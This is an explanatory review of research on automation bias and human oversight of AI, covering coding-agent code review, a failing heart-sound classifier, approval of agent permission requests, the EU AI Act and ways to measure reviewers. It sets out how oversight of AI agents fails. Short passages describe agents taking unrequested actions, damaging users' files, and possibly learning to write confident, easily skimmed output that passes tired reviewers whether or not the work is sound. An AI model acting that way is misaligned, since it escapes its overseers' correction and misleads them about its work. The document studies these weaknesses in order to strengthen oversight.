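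AI output can also be wrong without looking wrong. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* describes AI models that classify recordings of the heart's electrical activity. When a recording is unlike those used in training, for example because someone misplaced an electrode, a model may give a wrong answer and still assign it a high probability. That probability is the model's only measure of doubt, so these errors often come without warning.

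*Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* reports a similar problem with models that estimate the percentage of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pumps out with each beat. On poor images, the models tend to give values in the normal range, between 50% and 70%, whatever the patient's true value. This is like a temperature gauge stuck on "normal", but a doctor who looks at the image may notice that it is poor.

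Systems that write text may add another difficulty, because fluent, confident language can make an answer seem more certain than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

The earlier findings should apply best to AI output that resembles an older display. A "normal" or "abnormal" label on a heart sound is much like a warning light, and an agent's request for permission to run a command is much like a security warning. The findings are less certain to apply to a page of new code, which gives people nothing familiar to get used to.

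### Programmers and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how 36 people with at least basic Python skills checked an agent's code. Each person did six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, silently wrong on another and visibly wrong on the third.

Participants could hand in the code only after it passed a set of automatic checks. The checks passed code with a silent error but failed code with a visible one, and a comment explained the problem. The researchers told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

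In one task, the program had to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors (39%). They missed or failed to fix the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly lower after failures than after successes (4.12 vs. 4.30 in the first round, 3.94 vs. 4.22 in the second).

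Dissanayake and colleagues used messages to the agent, test runs and edits to work out how far each person had got:

| How the task ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Tested for plausible errors, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the error but did not fix it | 4 |
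| Fixed the error | 28 |

People accepted the result without looking further in only six of the 43 failures. In 23 others, they made general checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own work. Like the hourly plotting on the Royal Majesty, these checks took effort but had little chance of finding the error. People who only wanted to save effort would have skipped them, so these participants presumably thought the checks were useful.

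The average of 39% depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed an error that made a timetable program merge two classes if one began just as the other ended. The average is therefore not an estimate of how often programmers catch errors in general.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not significantly better at checking it.

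Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Fixing an error takes time once it is found, so this difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped those who missed it. People who fixed the error also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%). They may have been reading and thinking, or waiting for the agent to answer.

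The eye-tracking results were inconsistent. Overall, people made fewer fixations per minute on tasks where they corrected the error than on tasks where they didn't (147 compared with 167). But the 16 people who corrected one silent error and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute on the task they got right. These rates don't show whether people who missed an error never looked at the faulty line or looked at it without noticing the error.

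*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), another eye-tracking study, finds that people spend longer on code labelled as AI-written but don't examine it more thoroughly. It also describes earlier research in which such a label shifted reviewers' gaze from the code to its tests. Looking at the tests would not have helped reviewers catch the silent errors that Dissanayake and colleagues studied, because all of those errors passed the tests.

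### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, and one of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the visible failure made people more careful but that a single success undid this.

The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. It is also puzzling, because across the experiment people fixed about 40% of silent errors, whether these came before or after the visible failure in a round. If a failure makes people careful and the effect wears off, they should return to about 40%, not fall to 9% (one in 11). If people had a 40% chance of fixing each error and the tasks were independent, a result that low would happen only about 3% of the time. Perhaps the correct task made people more trusting than they had been at the start, or perhaps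 these six people were less skilled or less careful than the rest.

The effect of an early failure lasted longer in Manzey and colleagues' life-support simulation, but the students already knew which readings to check. The programmers had to work out a new test for each task, so even if they had been more suspicious, they might not have known what to do.

Between the two rounds, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three solutions. Participants then fixed 51% of silent errors, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make extra checks (92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second), but they more often tested the task's particular requirements and recognized what the results meant. One participant explained that failing a task that had seemed to go well made them think the questions probably contained traps.

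This fits the earlier finding that people learn from seeing how a system fails. However, everyone received the feedback, so the improvement could also have come from practice. Although people became better at checking, their average confidence on the tasks with silent errors hardly changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound classifier

People who oversee AI also have to notice when a system that used to work no longer does. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students.

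Each participant classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers said the system had been right 96% of the time in validation, but they had set its answers in advance. It classified nine of the first ten recordings correctly, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

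Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to see the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half classified each recording first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. The researchers expected classifying first to help, because people who have already formed a judgment can compare it with the advice.

Participants' final answers were 81% correct in the first block of ten and 58% correct in the last. They were not simply following the AI, since that would have given them a score of zero in the last block, but they would have done better without it. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's advice, unaided accuracy did not fall significantly, and in the last three blocks it was higher than accuracy with the advice. Some people must therefore have changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice.

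Only six of the 48 said afterwards that they had noticed the system becoming less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18.

Answering first did not help. In the last block, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer were correct in 52% of their final answers, compared with 65% for people who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 11 experiments, so it is weak evidence that answering first does harm.

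A loss of confidence may explain why the doctors deferred to the AI. Those in the group that answered first became less confident in their unaided answers over the session, even though their accuracy held steady. Trust in the AI also fell, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 out of 5 across both groups. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that many participants responded to disagreements by doubting themselves rather than the AI.

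Giving way to the AI was reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their errors are independent. The two should disagree on about 22% of recordings, and a doctor who gives way each time should be correct in six out of seven of those cases.

The doctors should have taken the number of disagreements as a warning. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so the same doctor would have disagreed with it on about eight recordings out of ten. If the AI were 96% accurate, eight or more disagreements would occur less than once in 5,000 sets of ten recordings. A doctor who considered each disagreement separately could make a sensible choice every time without noticing that there were too many.

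Of the four explanations, trust fits this experiment best. Economy of attention does not explain the behavior of the group that answered first well, because they had already done the work and could have kept their answers with no further effort. They considered whether they or the AI was right, and too often decided it was the AI, apparently because they believed it was more reliable than they were. Their trust therefore does not look like the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes.

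The experiment compressed a decline that might take months into a single session. A real system might also fail only on certain patients, which could be harder to notice. But doctors in a clinic can examine the patient and may later learn the true diagnosis, so they have other ways to discover the failure.

### Whether explanations help

One proposed way to help people notice an AI system's errors is to have the system explain its answers. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias and can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

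An AI system's explanation of its suggestion can direct attention to the wrong place. In a 2023 experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 92 radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps that highlighted the areas on which the AI based its suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the suggestion was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

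Changing the amount of detail does not reliably solve the problem. Cecil and colleagues found that complicated explanations took more mental effort. Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 psychiatrists to choose antidepressants and found that very simple explanations were particularly misleading when the AI was wrong. Naiseh and colleagues tried several kinds of explanation with 41 people who screened chemotherapy prescriptions, but none significantly improved their ability to detect bad advice.

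Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found an exception in experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. Economy of attention predicts this, because a good explanation makes an answer easier to check, which an explanation that only makes the answer sound more convincing does not do. For the faulty billing program, a note that nobody had tested refunds would have been more useful than a fluent explanation of the code.

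Other methods make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) required some of their 199 participants to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, to wait for it, or to ask for it. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants liked them less because they took more effort. Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw the AI's answer before making their own judgment were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

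These results conflict with Schlicker and colleagues' finding that answering first did not help. Heart sounds may be a harder case, because a doctor can form a judgment without being confident enough to defend it. Romeo and Conti also describe a 2023 study by Cabitza and colleagues, which found that answering first can make people cling to their own view, or trust the AI too much later when it agrees with them.

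Some studies in the review found no automation bias. In one, Selten and colleagues gave advice to 124 police officers, who mainly accepted it when it matched what they already thought. Romeo and Conti reply that this can't explain why some people follow advice they say they doubt, such as the radiologists in a 2021 experiment who rated AI advice as poorer but relied on it anyway. Both patterns could occur, since officers with a firm opinion about a case have more reason to resist advice than doctors who are unsure.

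### Approving what an agent asks to do

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command, change a file or send a message. These requests are repeated in much the same form, and most are harmless, so they are a good place to look for learned ignoring.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests from the company's coding agent. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 in 100 requests were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. But they may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different design.

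A test with a planted error gives better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment, and partway through the session one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was usually recognizable. About 17% of testers refused the command when it appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

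Learned ignoring would produce this decline, but tiredness could too. Testers who click through requests quickly may also reach 50 sooner, so the later figure could include more of the least careful ones. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with its own automated check, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

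Software developers describe a mixture of habit and selective attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges, as people rationing their attention should. One interviewee complained that careful checking would defeat the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

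People who check the work of AI systems may eventually stop being asked to approve each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Anthropic's agent let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions and give it more autonomy as they gain experience. Experienced users may have learned that the agent is reliable, or they may just be tired of answering its requests.

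The number of requests is not the only thing that affects how people respond to them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The three groups saw different numbers of requests:

| How the agent got permission | Average number of requests | Share of requests for unasked-for actions that people approved |
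|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| Asked when an AI model judged it necessary | 10.0 | 46% |
| Followed rules that the person had set in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

People who had set their own rules approved the most bad requests, perhaps because writing the rules made them feel protected. If the main cause were that people were tired of being asked, the group with 18 requests should have approved the most. The comparison is not fully random, since Yan later recruited extra people for only one of these groups, and 18 requests are far fewer than a programmer may see in a day.

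People also distinguished between the actions, so they were evidently reading the requests. When the agent asked about everything, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some approvals may not have been misses, because a person can notice that nobody asked for a phone call and still be happy for the agent to make it.

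Reading an AI agent's request does not always tell users what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that users' review of requests contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, and rereading the request would not reveal what that is.

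### Lack of attention or lack of skill

Under all four explanations, people could have caught the error if they had paid attention or questioned the system. This is often doubtful with AI output, because someone who doesn't know what correct code or a normal scan looks like can examine the output carefully and still accept an error.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

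| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups looked almost equally capable when the suggestions were right, and clearly differed only when the suggestions were wrong. The inexperienced radiologists may have been unable to rate those scans themselves, or they may have had the right rating in mind and dropped it for the suggested one. Finding out which would require unaided ratings of the same scans. The very experienced group presumably had the skill to rate most of those scans correctly, yet got more than half wrong, so a lack of skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

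Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience and knowledge of the field protect most against automation bias. Knowing about AI is not a simple substitute for these. Horowitz and Kahn studied 9,000 people and found that those who knew a moderate amount about AI relied on it too much, while those who knew the most relied on it appropriately.

People may miss errors because they have trouble telling right from wrong answers or because they are reluctant to object, and signal detection theory can help separate the two. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the right ones. In the standard model, these rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, where a higher criterion means more reluctance to object. About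 a quarter of the ratings were wrong, so if misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best criterion would be about 1.0. By that standard, the experts were not too reluctant to object, and they missed errors mainly because they had trouble telling right ratings from wrong ones.

Lack of skill seems to explain only some of the programmers' failures. It is the best explanation for the four people who recognized an error and couldn't fix it, and perhaps for the five whose own tests revealed an error they didn't recognize. It may also explain many of the general checks, because a person needs to understand a program to know where it is likely to fail. One participant admitted to understanding the expected output but not all of the code. But the share of silent errors people fixed nearly doubled between rounds, and nobody becomes a much better programmer in one session. Many of them seem to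 have had the necessary skill and not used it the first time.

Lack of skill does not explain why doctors gave up correct answers about heart sounds. Trust is a better explanation. Lack of skill is also a weak explanation for why the late testers approved dangerous commands, unless they were less skilled than the early ones. Learned ignoring fits their behavior better. Expectation could matter in both cases, but neither experiment tested whether people misperceived what was in front of them. The prevalence effect is unlikely to explain the programmers' misses, because the agent's first attempt was wrong in two-thirds of their tasks. If an agent made errors much less often, their rarity could make people miss a larger share of them.

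What would help depends on why the person missed the error. A reminder to look carefully may help a programmer who knows how to test refunds but didn't think to. A beginner who can't follow the code needs training, help from a colleague who can, or a simpler task. Beginners may not ask for that help, because they may not realize they need it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, they caught fewer errors than the other participants but were not correspondingly less confident.

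## Does adding a human reviewer make an automated system safer?

Companies and lawmakers often deal with the risk of AI errors by having a person check a system's output before anyone acts on it. Whether this makes the system safer depends on how many errors the reviewer catches, how many correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes, and how other people behave once they know someone is checking.

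### What a reviewer can add

Even reviewers who rely too much on a system catch some of its errors. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI was wrong about all of the last ten recordings, but participants classified 58% of them correctly.

Reviewers also have information that the system lacks. A doctor can examine the patient, and the user of an AI agent knows whether they wanted it to post in public. A system can also be accurate on average without being fair, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes judgments about justice and fairness among an overseer's tasks. The paper considers oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so adding a reviewer isn't enough by itself.

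Finally, a reviewer can be held responsible. A rejected job applicant can ask a person to explain the decision and reconsider it. Responsibility may also make reviewers more careful. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

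### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Its *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires providers (the companies that develop these systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

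The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers (the organisations that use the systems) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider has to help these overseers stay aware of automation bias, while the deployer decides how many outputs the overseers check per hour and what other work they do. The deployer's choices may matter more, since people in the earlier experiments missed many errors even after a warning.

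Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or explicitly require anyone to measure the share they do catch. The Commission's guidelines on the article could still recommend a test.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. It did so mainly because the technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

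### How many errors remain

Suppose a system makes an error in 1 of 100 outputs. In the coding-agent experiment, programmers fixed 39% of silent errors. A reviewer who corrects errors at that rate leaves 0.61 errors per 100 outputs. The programmers fixed only 9% when a correct task followed a visible failure, and a reviewer at that rate leaves 0.91. Both rates come from a small experiment in which the researchers chose the errors, so they are only examples here.

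Either reviewer is better than none if nothing else changes. But reviewers sometimes change a correct output into a wrong one. Let p be the system's error rate, q the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Then:

Remaining error rate = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)s

The reviewer reduces the number of errors only if pq is greater than (1 − p)s, where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, q is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of correct outputs the reviewer makes wrong. Here there are 99 correct outputs for every wrong one, so even a careful reviewer has many chances to introduce an error. A reviewer who corrects 39% of errors adds more than they remove if they spoil more than about one correct output in 250. For a reviewer who corrects 9%, the limit is one in 1,100.

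| Errors remaining per 100 outputs | Reviewer corrects 39% | Reviewer corrects 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Reviewer spoils 1 correct output in 1,000 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Reviewer spoils 1 correct output in 100 | 1.60 | 1.90 |
| System's error rate doubles | 1.22 | 1.82 |

The same reviewer can improve a poor system and make a good one worse. The experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the right ones. Suppose their ratings replaced the system's whenever they disagreed, and their replacements for wrong ratings were always correct. If 25 of every 100 ratings were wrong, as in that experiment, review would reduce the errors to 21.5. If only 1 in 100 were wrong, review would increase the errors to about 10.5. Reviewers would probably object less often if they found that errors were rare, but then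 they would also miss a larger share of them.

Counting errors this way can undervalue reviewers, because one who responds to a correct output by asking for a second opinion takes up time but leaves the output intact. Some mistakes are also much worse than others. If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a spoiled output, the 39% reviewer is worth having unless they spoil more than about one correct output in 13.

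The last row of the table shows what can happen if designers take less care because they know someone will check. An increase from 1 error per 100 outputs to 1.64 cancels the benefit of the reviewer who catches 39% of errors, and an increase to 1.10 cancels the benefit of the one who catches 9%. The problem is worse if designers overestimate the reviewer. A designer who expects review to catch 90% of errors might release a system that makes 10 errors per 100 outputs, thinking that only one will get through, when about six would get past the 39% reviewer. The experiments on reviewers can't show how often designers do this, because the researchers set the systems' error rates.

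Adding a second reviewer, as the EU requires for biometric matches, helps most if the two tend to miss different errors. Two independent reviewers who each correct 39% of errors would leave 0.37 errors per 100 outputs. But some errors are hard for almost everyone. In the coding experiment, nine of 12 people fixed one error and only one of 12 fixed another. A second programmer of the same ability would raise the chance of a fix from 75% to 94% for the first error, but only from 8% to 16% for the second.

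### Whether overseeing a system wears away the skills it needs

These calculations treat a reviewer's ability as fixed, but automation can reduce it, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued about operators of industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then expect a person to notice when the automation fails. The operator has to take over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than normal running, yet the automation has taken away most of the practice that maintains that skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

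*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand their work to an agent get less practice at it, so they become worse at judging whether the agent did it well. They also have to approve so many actions that they stop thinking about each one.

Mitchell and colleagues add a risk that Bainbridge's operators did not face. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, training could produce agents that write more of these, whether or not the work is sound. The approval rate would then rise as review got worse. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible result and have not measured it.

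The evidence that skills decline is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity, and another in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which using AI to learn a new programming library made people worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. These studies concern writing, working habits and learning, whereas a direct test would measure how many errors the same reviewers catch when they start the job and again months later. A decline within one session, like that seen in people approving an agent's commands, could be a lapse of attention that goes away after a night's sleep.

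One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. This is a good reason to think overseeing agents is harder, but it does not show that people can't learn to do it, and the programmers in the coding-agent experiment did improve between rounds.

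### Flawed systems and misplaced blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies therefore give false reassurance, and that governments can use a requirement for human oversight to justify adopting a flawed algorithm without fixing it. Green recommends that before adopting an algorithm, agencies show that it suits the task and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose.

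Article 14 describes oversight as a protection against risks that remain after providers have met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy. On paper, then, a provider can't use a reviewer to excuse an inaccurate system. But Green's objection still applies if regulators accept that oversight is effective without asking how many errors the reviewers catch.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident, people tend to blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that the operator had little control over. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and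 left the pilots to deal with a situation they did not understand.

This weakens the argument that a reviewer is useful because someone can be held responsible. A reviewer who catches 9% of the system's errors will have approved the other 91%, and each approval may carry that person's name. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job well. It is unfair to blame a reviewer for missing an error if their employer gave them too little time or information to find it. Investigators can avoid this by examining more than the actions of the person at the display. The NTSB blamed the officers of the Royal Majesty for relying too much on automation, but it also blamed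 the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge system.

### Amazon's argument against routine approval

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register that putting a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". According to The Next Web, which reported on the interview, Brandwine said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Brandwine compared them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after many false ones. This is the learned-ignoring explanation, which Brandwine supported with the analogy rather than with measurements of Amazon's reviewers.

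Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it acted for. That employee remains responsible for any damage, even if nobody approved the individual steps. Elish's concern could apply too, because the employee may not be able to predict what the agent will do. But someone who chooses an agent's task and permissions has more control than someone who only sees a stream of requests.

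Amazon Web Services' *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends that a person make the final decision on high-consequence actions, such as moving money or changing important data. It warns that people asked to approve everything start approving automatically, "shifting liability to humans who have been placed in a position to fail". For routine actions, it relies on fixed limits outside the agent that control which tools and data the agent can use.

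Some evidence supports putting automated safeguards first. In the test of dangerous commands described earlier, an automated check blocked 89% of the commands and people refused 13.6%. If people refused the same share of the commands that got past the check, adding human review would raise the total stopped only to about 90.5%. People might do better if they noticed different problems from the ones the check was designed to find, or worse if the remaining commands were harder to recognise as dangerous.

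AWS also recommends giving agents more freedom as they prove reliable. Organisations would record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened, then stop requiring prior approval where the records show lasting agreement. This could go wrong as it did with Vogel's fuel gauge, where the driver counted every reading as a success. A reviewer who approves everything will always agree with the agent, and a silent error may not appear in the record of what happened. The records would be more convincing if someone independently checked a random sample of the approved actions.

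Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon also has a commercial reason to want fewer checks, because it sells services for running agents and human approval slows agents down. That is a reason to ask for data, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, different work or retraining. This proposal has the best experimental support, because planted targets improved detection in laboratory searches, though mainly for the kind of target planted. It is less certain whether this also works for AI output, where errors vary much more than weapons in luggage do.

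Measuring one reviewer accurately takes a lot of work. To estimate a catch rate of about 39% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an employer would need about 90 planted errors. At one planted error per 100 outputs, the reviewer would have to check about 9,000 outputs. The employer would also need to measure how often the reviewer spoils correct outputs. To be 95% confident that a reviewer with that catch rate does more good than harm, the employer would have to see the reviewer handle about 760 correct outputs without spoiling any. Employers could get an answer sooner by combining the results of several reviewers, but the combined result could hide a reviewer who misses almost everything.

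Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the agent. These figures are easier to collect but harder to interpret, since reviewers may get faster by becoming either careless or more skilled. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to improve the figures. For example, a reviewer judged on review time could leave each request open for longer.

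### Limiting how much people review

In four workshops, Faas and colleagues gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or on places where they expected the AI to be weak. The workshops recorded people's experiences, so they don't show that checking selectively catches more errors.

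Giving reviewers fewer outputs to check helps only if those outputs contain enough of the errors. Someone who checks a random tenth of the outputs can catch at most about a tenth of the errors, however careful they are. But suppose the riskiest fifth of the outputs contains 60% of the errors, and a reviewer who checks only that fifth has more time for each output and corrects 70% of the errors in it. That reviewer removes 42% of all errors, slightly more than the 39% removed by a reviewer who checks everything.

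Deciding which actions need human review matters as much as the review itself. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises letting agents read data freely, requiring one person's approval for low-risk changes, and setting stricter rules for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It also warns against letting a language model decide alone which actions are risky, because text written by an attacker could cause the model to classify a dangerous request as harmless. Fixed rules avoid this problem, but they can sort actions only by features someone thought of in advance.

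Evidence that fewer requests lead to better decisions is mixed. Testers refused fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated, but in Yan's experiment the group that saw the most requests approved the smallest share of the bad ones. The evidence for breaks is stronger, at least for watching a display, since a half-hour rest restored performance in Mackworth's clock test.

### Testing whether reviewers understand what they approve

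Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies that use AI to develop new AI systems. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. They would need to understand its design and how the code behaves thoroughly, but would not have to explain things that nobody in the field yet understands, such as the underlying reasons for a model's behaviour. If they failed, they would have to stop developing that work, and any release that depended on it, until they had fixed the problem. Repeated failures would bring stronger penalties, including the withdrawal of earlier releases.

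Bodkin and colleagues found evidence that such audits might be needed. In leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had increased while human review comments per line had fallen. But comments are only a rough measure of attention, since good code needs fewer of them and a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it. The argument that audits would help rests partly on Mosier and colleagues' finding that people check more when they are held accountable, but that experiment did not test audits of this kind.

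An audit could reveal that a reviewer lacks the knowledge to do the job. Planted errors alone can't establish this, because a reviewer might also miss them through inattention. An audit would be less useful for reviewers who have the knowledge but don't act on it. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment might have passed a test on classifying the recordings, yet some gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed.
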